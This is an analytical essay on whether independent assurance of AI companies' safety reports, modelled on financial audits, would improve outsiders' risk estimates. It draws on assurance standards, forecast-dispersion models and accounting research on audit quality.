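# Would Independent Assurance of AI Companies' Safety Reports Improve Outsiders' Risk Assessments?

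## What does it mean to have an AI company's safety report assured?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on the models' dangers and safeguards. An independent practitioner assures a report by stating a conclusion, based on evidence, about whether it meets set criteria. The most familiar form of assurance is the audit of a company's financial statements. Companies also buy assurance for their greenhouse gas and sustainability reports, but the practice is still new in AI.

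Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for extending assurance to AI. They say people cannot tell from published information alone how far to trust an AI company, because many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret. They propose auditors with deep access to non-public information, and they grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to the confidence each audit warrants.

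The question is whether an auditor's opinion on an AI company's safety reports would improve outside assessors' estimates of the company's risk. Outside assessors are those who must estimate that risk without inside access, such as insurers pricing a policy, investors, regulators, forecasters and the organisations that rate AI companies on safety.

### What the companies publish

A safety disclosure is any statement an AI company publishes about its models' dangers or its safeguards. Most of the substantive information is in safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports.

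A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, was the fifth version that year. The typical claim in a framework is a commitment tied to a threshold. Anthropic, for example, commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. The thresholds can be fairly specific. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened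 target given only a high-level goal. Frameworks have also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI.

A system card accompanies the release of a particular model, and its claims are findings about that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is dated September 1 and runs to about 200 pages. It states that the model does not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, states that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

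Anthropic's risk reports cover all of the company's models and come out on their own schedule. The first under its current policy, published in February 2026, evaluated how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures against misuse and malfunction. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

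Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A threshold with two written conditions gives an outsider something specific to check. "Low" is the conclusion of a long argument, so checking it means going through the whole argument.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out the general rules for assurance on anything other than past financial information. Its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes standards for accountants worldwide. The rules weren't written with AI in mind, but each part can be applied to an AI company.

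Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The AI company is the responsible party, which means it is accountable for the models, and it usually wrote the report too. The practitioner examines the report and reaches a conclusion. The users are the people who will rely on that conclusion, and they must include someone other than the company. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or a user, but the company may hire the practitioner and often does.

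The IAASB distinguishes the underlying subject matter from the information about it. In an AI company's safety report, the subject matter is the model and its abilities, and the information is the company's written account of them. The practitioner's conclusion is about the account. This is clearest in attestation, the form of assurance in which the company makes the claim and the practitioner reports on whether it holds. (In a "direct" engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.) Attestation still involves checking much more than the text. In the IAASB's example of a greenhouse gas statement, someone who only compiled the statement would accept the meter readings, whereas a practitioner would test the meters' calibration where it mattered. The counterpart in AI might be testing the software that graded the model's answers.

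Criteria are the benchmarks against which the practitioner judges the report. They can come from law, a recognised body of experts or a document developed for the purpose, and a company's own safety framework would be an obvious candidate. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them. Vague expectations do not qualify. Criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low one, so a practitioner cannot make up for bad criteria by offering less assurance.

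An assurance practitioner needs enough evidence of appropriate quality. For an AI company, this could include test transcripts, score sheets and records of which model version each test used. Brundage and colleagues would add model internals, governance records and staff interviews. Few accountants can judge a virology test. The IAASB allows a practitioner to rely on an expert from another field, but the practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

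The practitioner looks for misstatements, meaning false, incomplete or misleading statements in the report, whether made by error or by intent. Ordinary errors do occur. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a set of health tests after a misconfigured evaluation had produced wrong ones. A misstatement prevents a clean conclusion only if it is material, which means it could change a reasonable user's decision. A practitioner who finds a material misstatement issues a qualified conclusion, or an adverse one if the problem affects the whole report. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion.

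Assurance differs from other outside work in that it produces a written conclusion. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, an accountant performs a list of checks and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion from them. Consultants advise their client. The IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance" and "audit" in such reports. Under that rule, much of what people in AI call auditing would need another name.

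### Limited and reasonable assurance

A practitioner gives either limited or reasonable assurance, and the wording of the conclusion shows which. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes examples of both. For limited assurance, the practitioner writes that, based on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report is not fairly presented in all material respects. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner states directly that the report "is fairly presented, in all material respects", under the named criteria.

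The double negative is deliberate, because a practitioner who does less work will have fewer things come to their attention. The specimen for limited assurance includes a warning that the level is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. The size of the gap varies, since the IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above the level that raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. An insurer therefore can't tell from the label alone how hard the practitioner looked, and needs to read the summary of the work done that accompanies a limited conclusion.

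Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The IAASB adds that a wrong conclusion would sometimes have such serious consequences for users that any lower level of assurance would not be meaningful to them. A report on catastrophic risk seems to be such a case.

### Testing, checking, complying, accepting

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "third-party assessment" loosely for at least four different jobs: testing a model, checking that a report is true, checking that a company follows its own policy, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. A company might claim, for example, that "this model does not reach our biological-risk threshold". Anthropic made almost exactly this claim about Claude Mythos 5.1. Its threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists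 the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic based its finding on several kinds of evidence. Outside and in-house experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight on a par with a world-leading expert. No one gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell below the threshold because its original ideas were weak, its judgment was poor and it made errors that only an expert would catch.

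**Testing the model.** A tester would try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1, using methods the tester chose. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a robustness assessment. It produces new evidence about the model. If the tester's biologists found the model as useful as a world-leading colleague, that would seriously weaken the claim. If they found it mediocre, that would support the claim but wouldn't show whether Anthropic had described its own tests correctly, since a tester can do this work without reading the system card.

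**Checking that the report is true.** Here the checker starts from the card. Do the score sheets give a median of 2? Did another panel give higher ratings that the company left out? The Frontier Model Forum calls this work confirmation and divides it into rerunning key tests, reviewing whether the tests measure what they should, and following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. On Mythos 5.1, a checker following the reasoning would want to know how Anthropic squared its finding with the crop-disease exercise, in which generalists with the model nearly matched specialists. (Five teams make a very small sample, and their task was to protect a crop rather than to design a weapon, so there may be a good answer.)

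The card also seems inconsistent on a smaller point, which is what version of the model was tested. Anthropic introduces its summary of findings by saying that all the evaluations ran on the final version. A few pages later, it says that several scores came from an earlier version with safeguards removed, and that the experts generally used that earlier version, which it considers representative. This may just be loose drafting, but a practitioner would have to find out and decide whether it mattered.

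Outsiders have already done some checking of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the dangers of automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its opinion (METR, 2026).

An assurer can also **check that the company follows its own policy**, using the safety framework as the benchmark. For Anthropic, this means checking whether it ran the required tests when the policy required them, used the right definition of the threshold, which it revised in May 2026, and applied the safeguards that go with the result. Lapses can be mundane. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Even full compliance would not show that the threshold is set in the right place.

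Even if the model is below the threshold, the card is accurate and the company kept to its policy, someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and considers the risk that remains after its safeguards "low, but still not negligible". Whether the public should bear that risk in return for what the model offers depends on values and on who has the right to choose, so no one can settle it from score sheets.

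Assuring a safety report means checking whether the report is true. Assurance can also cover policy compliance if the company publishes a statement that it complied, because the practitioner can check that statement like any other claim. The practitioner may also test the model to gather evidence, but someone else decides whether to accept the risk. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" more broadly than accountants would, to include both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

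### Accuracy and agreement

Better estimates from outside assessors could mean more accurate ones or ones that are closer together. Researchers who study financial analysts measure the two separately, using forecast error for the difference between a forecast and what happened, and forecast dispersion for the spread of different forecasters' estimates of the same thing.

Write $f_i$ for the estimate of assessor $i$, $\bar f$ for the average of all $n$ estimates and $x$ for the outcome. The error of one assessor is $|f_i - x|$, and the variance of the estimates is a convenient measure of dispersion. With squared errors, the two are linked exactly:

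$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - x)^2 = (\bar f - x)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The average squared error of a group's estimates equals the squared error of their average plus their dispersion. Bringing the estimates closer together therefore improves accuracy unless it increases the squared error of their average by at least as much as it reduces their dispersion.

Suppose three insurers estimate how many serious security incidents an AI company will have next year. Their estimates are 2, 4 and 9, and the true number is 8. Their average estimate is 5, and their average squared error is about 17.7, of which 9 comes from the average being off and 8.7 from disagreement. If all three had first read an assured report and settled on 3, their disagreement would have fallen to zero, but their average squared error would have risen to 25. Something like this could happen if they took a clean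 opinion on a narrow set of claims as a verdict on the company's overall safety.

Dispersion is also easier to measure than error, because it requires only the estimates, which a researcher could collect now. Measuring error also requires an outcome to compare the estimates with, and the catastrophes that risk reports mainly cover will ideally never happen.

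## How could an auditor's opinion change outsiders' estimates?

An insurer that reads a clean opinion on a safety report learns that someone competent has checked the company's account, which is a reason to rely on it more. The insurer learns almost nothing new about the AI model itself. Whether relying more on the report improves the insurer's estimate depends on what else the insurer knows and on whether the report deserves the extra reliance.

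Accounting researchers have a standard way to work out how an auditor's opinion could change outsiders' estimates. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, modelled how financial analysts combine what they all know with what each knows alone to forecast company earnings. He, Sidhu and Taylor (2019), in *Audit Quality and Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, applied the model to audits. The same arithmetic works for any quantity that several people estimate partly from a shared report.

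### Common and private information

Suppose $N$ outside assessors are estimating $x$, the number of serious security incidents an AI company will have next year. Common information is what all of them have, such as the company's system cards and risk reports. Private information is what only one of them has, such as an insurer's claims files or the results of a few tests a forecaster ran on the AI model.

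The quality of each source is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. A source with precision 4 has a typical error of half an incident. Let the common information point to $c$ incidents, with precision $h$. Assessor $i$ also has a private signal $z_i = x + e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent of each other and, in the simplest version, all have precision $s$. The best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

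$$f_i = \frac{h\,c + s\,z_i}{h+s}$$

Subtracting this from the outcome splits the assessor's error in two:

$$x - f_i = \frac{h\,(x-c)}{h+s} - \frac{s\,e_i}{h+s}$$

The term containing $x-c$ is the same for every assessor, so a misleading report shifts every estimate by the same amount in the same direction, and comparing the estimates can't reveal the error. The term containing $e_i$ varies between assessors, which makes them disagree, but averaging their estimates tends to cancel it.

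Taking variances gives the expected dispersion $D$ and the expected squared error of the mean estimate, $SE$:

$$D = \frac{s}{(h+s)^2} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{h}{(h+s)^2} + \frac{D}{N}$$

The fraction $h/(h+s)^2$ is the common error, and $D/N$ is the private error that remains after averaging. A single assessor's expected squared error is the common error plus $D$, and this sum simplifies to $1/(h+s)$. Barron and colleagues divide by $N-1$ when they calculate dispersion, as statisticians do for a sample.

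Nobody can observe $h$ or $s$ directly. Researchers can observe the estimates and, eventually, the outcome, so Barron and colleagues also ran the formulas backwards. Subtracting $D/N$ from $SE$ leaves the common error, here called $C$, and the rest follows:

$$C = SE - \frac{D}{N} \qquad h = \frac{C}{(C+D)^2} \qquad s = \frac{D}{(C+D)^2} \qquad \rho = \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

Consensus, written $\rho$, is the share of an assessor's information that all the other assessors also have. Low dispersion ($D$) is ambiguous on its own, since assessors may agree because they all know a great deal or because they all depend on one source. A researcher needs $SE$ as well as $D$ to tell these cases apart. Both are long-run averages, so estimating them requires pooling many forecasts and outcomes.

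### A worked example

If five assessors have $h = s = 1$, each gives equal weight to the company's report and to private information. Dispersion is $1/4 = 0.25$, and the squared error of the mean is $0.25 + 0.25/5 = 0.30$. Working back from these two values gives $C = 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$ and $h = 0.25/0.5^2 = 1$, the value assumed at the start.

Now suppose assurance raises $h$ to 3 by improving the report itself. This could happen if the auditor finds mistakes and the company corrects them before publishing. *Theory on the Association between Audit Quality and the Accuracy and Dispersion* (2008) models this process for financial audits. In the model, reported earnings contain accounting errors on top of unpredictable shocks. Better auditors remove more of the errors, and analysts' forecasts become more accurate and less dispersed. Assurance could also raise $h$ without changing the report,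 if the report was already accurate but readers had been discounting it because they lacked proof.

Each assessor now gives the report three quarters of the weight. Dispersion falls by 75%, to $1/16 = 0.0625$, but the squared error of the mean falls by only a third, to $3/16 + 0.0625/5 = 0.20$. A single assessor's expected squared error falls by half, from 0.50 to 0.25.

The mean gains so little because every assessor sensibly relies on the report. Averaging therefore doesn't reduce the report's contribution to the error, while each private signal gets a small weight and is then divided by five. If the five assessors had no common information and simply averaged their private signals, the mean's expected squared error would also be 0.20, even though each assessor's own would be much higher, at 1. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*,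 proved that the mean gives common information too much weight. Their remedy is to move the current mean somewhat further in the direction it has just moved. Someone who could see all five private signals, and count the report only once, would have an expected squared error of $1/(3+5) = 0.125$.

So the benefit depends on who uses the estimates. An insurer that prices a policy from its own estimate gains a lot from a better report, more than a regulator who averages five experts' estimates.

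### Agreement is not accuracy

So far the report's errors have been random. Suppose instead that the company left out an unfavourable panel of experts, so that readers expect $b$ fewer incidents than they should. The auditor missed the omission and the readers don't know about it. Every estimate is then too low by a further $hb/(h+s)$, and the squared error of the mean becomes

$$SE = \frac{h}{(h+s)^2} + \frac{D}{N} + \left(\frac{h\,b}{h+s}\right)^2$$

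The bias does not change dispersion, because it shifts all the assessors' estimates together. If the report hides one incident ($b = 1$), the squared error of the mean is $0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55$ before assurance and $0.20 + 0.5625$, or about 0.76, after it. Assurance therefore makes the assessors agree far more closely but moves their mean estimate further from the truth.

| Case (five assessors, $s = 1$) | Dispersion | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of one assessor |
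|---|---|---|---|
| Unassured report, $h = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Assured report, $h = 3$ | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Unassured, with bias of 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Assured, with the same bias missed | 0.0625 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Readers assume $h = 3$, but it is still 1 | 0.0625 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

If the hidden bias exceeds the break-even value of about 0.57, assurance makes the mean estimate worse. The typical random error left in the assured report is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so a bias no larger than that error is enough to cancel the whole gain. For a single assessor, the break-even bias is higher, about 0.89, because a single assessor had more to gain from the better report.

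This calculation doesn't account for omissions the auditor finds, which is a little unfair because finding them is part of an auditor's job. In this example, if the audit reduced the bias from 1 to below about 0.79, a cut of roughly a fifth, the mean would be more accurate than it was without assurance.

The last row of the table is arguably more worrying, because the error rises even without bias. The auditor's opinion raises readers' confidence in the report without changing it. Readers treat the report as having precision 3 when its true precision is still 1, and the squared error of the mean nearly doubles, from 0.30 to 0.58. Dispersion falls to 0.0625, just as it does when the report improves, so anyone who judged assurance by whether insurers' estimates had converged would rate the two cases the same.

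A missed bias would also mislead researchers who ran the formulas backwards. In the example with $b = 1$, they would conclude that the precision of private information fell from 0.44 to 0.09 after assurance, when it was actually 1 throughout. Barron and colleagues warn that bias inflates the estimate of overall uncertainty and can raise or lower measured consensus, depending on how far the forecasters share it. They leave open how herding, where forecasters copy each other, would affect their measures. Herding would probably also occur among organisations that rate AI companies, because they can read each other's published grades.

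Assessors may have reasons to keep their assessments close to those of others. An insurer that prices far above its competitors loses business, and a rating organisation may not want to be alone in failing a company. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to be right but also want to match what others do. If $r$ is the weight they put on matching, they treat their private information as though its precision were only $(1-r)s$, because the public report is a better guide to what everyone else will do. With $r = 1/2$, the weight on the assured report in the example rises from 75% to about 86%. Although these people are rational, they overreact to public information and so magnify the effect of any error in it.

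Morris and Shin showed that more precise public information can therefore leave people further from the truth on average. This happens only when people's wish to match each other outweighs their wish to be right, and their private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. Outsiders are unlikely to know eight times as much about an AI company as its own reports reveal. *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed* (Chan, 2021) considers a case closer to AI, in which only some people have private information, and finds that the gain from a more precise public source always exceeds the loss from neglected private knowledge. Noise in an assured report is therefore a weak argument against assurance. Bias is a stronger one, because a slanted report's errors, unlike those in Morris and Shin's model, do not average out to zero. At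 a weight of 86%, a missed bias of 1 adds about 0.73 to the squared error instead of 0.56.

### When a better report widens disagreement

In the formula for $D$, raising $h$ always reduces dispersion. Real assessors' estimates can still diverge, partly because assessors start with different amounts of knowledge.

Kim and Verrecchia (1991), in *Trading Volume and Price Reactions to Public Announcements*, modelled traders whose private information varies in precision. Traders with less precise information revise their beliefs more after an announcement, because the news is a larger part of what they know. Suppose two insurers both expect four incidents, but the first insurer's information has a total precision of 1 and the second's has a total precision of 4. An assured report with a precision of 4 then indicates eight incidents. The first insurer raises its estimate to 7.2 and the second to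 6. Both are now better informed, but their estimates, which were the same before the report, differ by 1.2 incidents.

More often the same arithmetic brings people's estimates closer together. If the guesser had started at 2 and the other insurer at 7, they would have ended at 6.8 and 7.5, and the gap would have shrunk from 5 to 0.7. In Kim and Verrecchia's model, trading is proportional to the price change multiplied by a measure of how unequally informed the traders are. They found that the reaction to an announcement is larger when the announcement is more precise and when people knew less beforehand. Outsiders know little about AI companies' risks, so an assured report could change their estimates a lot, making them more or less accurate.

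All the traders in the 1991 model interpret the announcement the same way. Kim and Verrecchia dropped that assumption in 1994. In He and colleagues' summary of the later argument, some people are better than others at processing a disclosure, and a better disclosure gives them more material for insights that nobody else shares. Kimbrough, Tao and colleagues (2025) contrast the two papers in *Voluntary ESG Disclosure and Heterogeneous Beliefs among ESG Investors*. According to them, the earlier paper predicts that disclosure brings investors' beliefs closer together, while the later one shows that it can push those beliefs further apart if they differ to begin with. Their study concerns environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, whose readers often disagree about what counts as good performance.

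There is some evidence from markets that differences in interpretation matter. Shares sometimes change hands on an announcement that leaves the price unchanged, which would not happen if everyone understood the announcement alike. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, notes that critics of the 1991 model pointed to this kind of trading. One possible explanation is that each investor knows something about the error in the disclosure, such as how cautious the company's accounting is, and corrects for it. Similarly, a biologist reading about the crop-disease exercise in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 would have a view on how much defending a crop reveals about designing a weapon, while an actuary probably would not.

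Disagreement of this sort can be a good sign. Suppose five assessors start with almost no private information, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.05$. The dispersion of their estimates is about 0.045, because they all rely almost entirely on the company's report. A detailed, assured report then raises $h$ to 3 and gives each assessor enough material to form an independent view with a precision of 1. Dispersion rises by more than a third, to 0.0625, but a single assessor's expected squared error falls from 0.95 to 0.25.

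Assurance could also lead outsiders to gather less private information. An insurer may see little point in paying for its own tests if an auditor has already examined the report. If all five assessors in the original example stopped gathering private information once the report was assured, they would agree perfectly, but the squared error of their mean would be $1/3$, slightly worse than the 0.30 with the unassured report. The direction of the effect is an empirical question according to He and colleagues, whose estimates for financial audits suggest that private information becomes more precise.

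### Being checked and choosing to be checked

A company that expects its report to be checked has reason to prepare it more carefully, so assurance can improve a report before the auditor has found anything. Studies cited by He and colleagues associate better auditors with smaller "unexpected accruals", which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Researchers often treat these adjustments as a sign of manipulation. They are also poor predictors of future earnings, so forecasters benefit when they are smaller. The association doesn't prove that better auditors cause the improvement, since careful companies may be more likely to hire them.

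The mechanism is still plausible for AI. An AI company that knows someone will ask for its score sheets has a reason to confirm which version of the AI model produced each score before it publishes. In the forecasting model, this lowers $b$ and raises $h$ before the auditor arrives, so an audit with no findings may still have improved the report, and counting the errors auditors catch would understate their effect. Less helpfully, a company could also prepare by making fewer claims, or claims too vague to fault. Criteria that specify what a safety report has to cover would limit that.

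A company's decision to seek an audit can also inform outsiders. This effect is hard to separate from the value of the audit itself, because companies that choose an audit normally get both. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, by Lennox and Pittman, separates them using a 2004 change in British rules, after which many private companies no longer had to have an audit. The study concentrates on companies that were audited both before and after the change. They got the same assurance as before, and the only difference was that outsiders could now see they wanted it. Their credit ratings tended to rise, while companies that dropped their audits tended to be downgraded.

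An AI company that volunteers for a demanding audit could send a similar signal, but the signal is only as strong as the audit is hard to pass. If limited assurance on a few easily supported claims is available for a modest fee, a company with something to hide can buy it too, so outsiders should conclude very little from the purchase.

If the law required audits, outsiders could no longer learn anything from a company's decision to have one. *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, from ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, counts this as an argument against compulsory audits. But a requirement would also cover the companies that would otherwise refuse, and their reports may well be the ones that most need checking. The usual case for compulsion is that many people benefit from an audit without paying for it, and ISCA considers that case weak where there are few such people. Nearly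 all readers of an AI company's risk report would benefit without paying, so the case for compulsion is stronger here than for a small private firm with a handful of shareholders.

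## Do financial audits make analysts' forecasts better?

Analysts mostly follow listed companies, and nearly all of those must be audited. Researchers therefore have very few unaudited companies with published forecasts to study, so they compare companies that have better auditors with companies that have worse ones. To measure the effect of having an audit at all, they have to study private firms, where the outcomes are loans and credit ratings rather than forecasts.

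Researchers usually treat size as a sign of a better auditor. A few international firms audit most large companies, and researchers call them the "Big N" because their number has shrunk over the decades, to four today. These firms have more expertise and more reputation to protect. Researchers also often use specialisation, meaning an audit firm's share of the clients in a particular industry, as a sign of quality.

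### Clients of the largest audit firms

Behn, Choi and Kang (2008), in *Audit Quality and Properties of Analyst Earnings Forecasts*, found that earnings forecasts were more accurate and varied less from analyst to analyst for companies with a Big 5 auditor. Among clients of smaller audit firms, forecasts were also better when the auditor specialised in the client's industry. They found no such difference among clients of Big 5 firms.

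Companies with large auditors may be easier to forecast simply because they tend to be large and stable. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011), in *Can Big 4 versus non-Big 4 differences in audit-quality proxies be attributed…*, tested this on US data from 1988 to 2006. They matched clients of the Big 4 with clients of smaller firms that were about equally likely to have chosen a Big 4 auditor, based on their size and other traits. Among the matched companies, they found no statistically significant difference in forecast accuracy or in two other common measures of audit quality. They concluded that the differences between Big 4 clients and other companies on these measures largely reflect the clients' own characteristics.

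*The "Big N" Audit Quality Kerfuffle* (Cready, 2020) compares the two teams' estimates. Both teams divided the forecast error by the share price, so a gain of 0.01 means that the error was smaller by 1% of the share price. The sample sizes below are approximate values calculated from the width of Cready's intervals.

| Estimate | Sample | Gain in accuracy with a Big N auditor | 95% interval | Gain on a $20 share |
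|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues | 9,000 | 0.0315 | 0.0191 to 0.0436 | 63 cents |
| Lawrence and colleagues, all companies | 28,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0007 to 0.0077 | 8 cents |
| Lawrence and colleagues, matched companies | 2,900 | 0.0031 | −0.0009 to 0.0070 | 6 cents |

Matching reduced the estimate by only about a quarter, from 0.0042 to 0.0031. The interval after matching includes zero, but it also includes most of the values that were plausible before matching. Cready objects that Lawrence and colleagues, and many who cite them, read "not significant" as "no effect". If the true gain were 0.0042, the matched comparison would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

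DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that the result depended on how the matching was set up. According to Cready, they reran the analysis with comparable designs and usually found significant differences. Lawrence and colleagues replied that matching still reduced the effect on unexplained accruals by 61% to 83%. This exchange did not settle whether analysts do better, because accruals are only indirectly related to forecasts.

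The much larger drop in the table comes before any matching. Lawrence and colleagues' estimate for all companies is less than a seventh of Behn and colleagues', and the two intervals don't overlap. Cready offers some possible reasons. Lawrence and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, unlike Behn and colleagues. Behn and colleagues excluded forecasts that missed by more than one and a half times the share price but left other large misses unchanged, while Lawrence and colleagues capped extreme values. Behn and colleagues' model also corrected for companies choosing their own auditors. None of these choices is outlandish, and since the estimate changes this much with them, it could be several times too high or too low.

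Squaring Cready's partial correlations implies that having a Big N auditor explains about 0.3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in forecast accuracy in Behn and colleagues' data, and less than 0.1% in either of the later comparisons. The best guess is probably a small gain in accuracy. Cready's figures don't measure the size of the reduction in dispersion.

### A strict auditor can make a good forecast look bad

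Researchers measure forecast error against the earnings a company reports, which the auditor also influences. Suppose analysts expect $2.00 a share and the company really earned $1.90. If the auditor is lax, managers can inflate reported earnings to $2.00, and the forecast looks perfect. With a strict auditor they report $1.90, and the forecast is off by 10 cents.

Wu and Wilson (2015), in *Audit Quality and Analyst Forecast Accuracy*, argue that earlier studies contradict each other because most used forecasts from the end of the year, when managers know what number they have to hit. A good auditor makes those forecasts more accurate by making last year's accounts more useful, but also less accurate by stopping managers from meeting the target artificially. Wu and Wilson therefore prefer forecasts made at the beginning of the year, when the first effect should dominate.

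Wu's *Audit firm industry specialisation and analyst forecast accuracy* consistently found that those earlier forecasts were more accurate for clients of specialist auditors. The gain was larger for companies with riskier operations and for weaker analysts, such as those with less experience or a smaller employer, who rely more on published accounts. We would expect this pattern if the audits improved the forecasts, because analysts with little private information have the most to gain from a better report. Other explanations are possible, but if the gain came from careful companies happening to hire specialists, it would not obviously be larger for weaker analysts.

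Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries in *Audit Quality, Legal and Disclosure Environments, and Analysts' Forecast Accuracy*, which studied multinational companies with shares also listed in the United States. The link between audit quality and forecast accuracy was stronger where law and disclosure rules were weak, and they suggest that an audit can partly substitute for those rules.

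By contrast, Chi and Ziebart (2017), in *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts*, found that managers' own forecasts were less precise, had larger errors and were biased downwards at companies with Big 5 auditors. Managers who can't count on adjusting the accounts later may prefer to give low, vague forecasts. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Wu and Wilson's argument.

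### Revisions just after the results

Most of these studies compare forecasts that draw on many sources besides the accounts. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the accounts by looking at how analysts revised their forecasts when audited results came out. Their sample covered 25,111 company-years for 5,353 US companies between 1985 and 2015, and included only analysts who had made a forecast in the 60 days before the announcement and revised it in the 30 days after. They used the formulas described earlier to calculate the change in the precision of common and private information from the change in forecast error and dispersion.

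Both kinds of precision tended to improve more when the auditor was a Big N firm or an industry specialist. Consensus, the share of an analyst's information that other analysts also have, rose more too. So in this data, better audits seem to make analysts rely more on the accounts without making their own insights worse.

These results are weaker than the sample size suggests. About 94% of the companies had a Big N auditor, so there are few others to compare them with. The estimates also can't be converted into cents per share, because He and colleagues replaced most of their measures with ranks within each industry and year. Moving up one place in the Big N ranking is associated with moving up about half a place in the ranking for common precision, but an analyst can't work out from this how much smaller the forecast error will be.

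The ranks look suspect. After ranking, having a Big N auditor correlates at 0.70 with the size of a company's earnings surprise, and there is no obvious reason for companies with big auditors to have bigger surprises. A likely cause is that industries differ in size. The average rank is 5.5 in an industry of 10 companies and 100.5 in an industry of 200. Unless the ranks are rescaled, every ranked variable averages higher in the larger industry, so any two of them will correlate when the industries are pooled. The other ranked variables in the regressions would absorb some of this effect, but probably not all. He and colleagues say they got similar results when they ranked the whole sample together and controlled for industry and year. That should avoid the problem, but they don't print the figures.

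They also had to drop cases in which the formulas produced a negative precision for common information, which is impossible in the model. With those cases included, the average change in consensus after results is negative rather than positive. They write that private precision rose on average, but in their table it fell, with a median change close to zero. Their finding is therefore that private precision rose more, or fell less, where the auditor was better.

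He and colleagues tried to account for the fact that companies choose their own auditors. When they matched companies on recorded traits, the results for specialist auditors sometimes held and sometimes became much weaker, with no clear pattern. The association was still positive when they compared each company with itself over time. They also compared US and foreign companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services US auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect auditors' work. In 13,546 company-years from 1998 to 2007, analysts' information improved more around results for US companies than for foreign ones after the Act.

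That comparison helps because individual companies did not choose the law. But the Act also made changes beyond auditing, such as requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts and increasing the risk of lawsuits over financial reports. Those changes could have improved forecasts by making companies more careful, even if auditing had made no difference.

### Do analysts pay attention to the auditor?

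Judging by what analysts talk about, audits don't improve their forecasts much. He and colleagues cite an analysis by Donovan and others of companies' conference calls with analysts, who rarely mentioned the audit or asked about it. They also cite a 2015 survey by Brown and others, in which analysts rated a Big 4 audit as a relatively unimportant sign of good earnings. The analysts in that survey mostly covered large companies, nearly all of which have a Big 4 auditor, so they may have learned little from the auditor's name. Donovan, Frankel and colleagues (2014) go further in *Issues raised by studying DeFond and Zhang*, questioning whether differences in audit quality among listed companies interest investors much.

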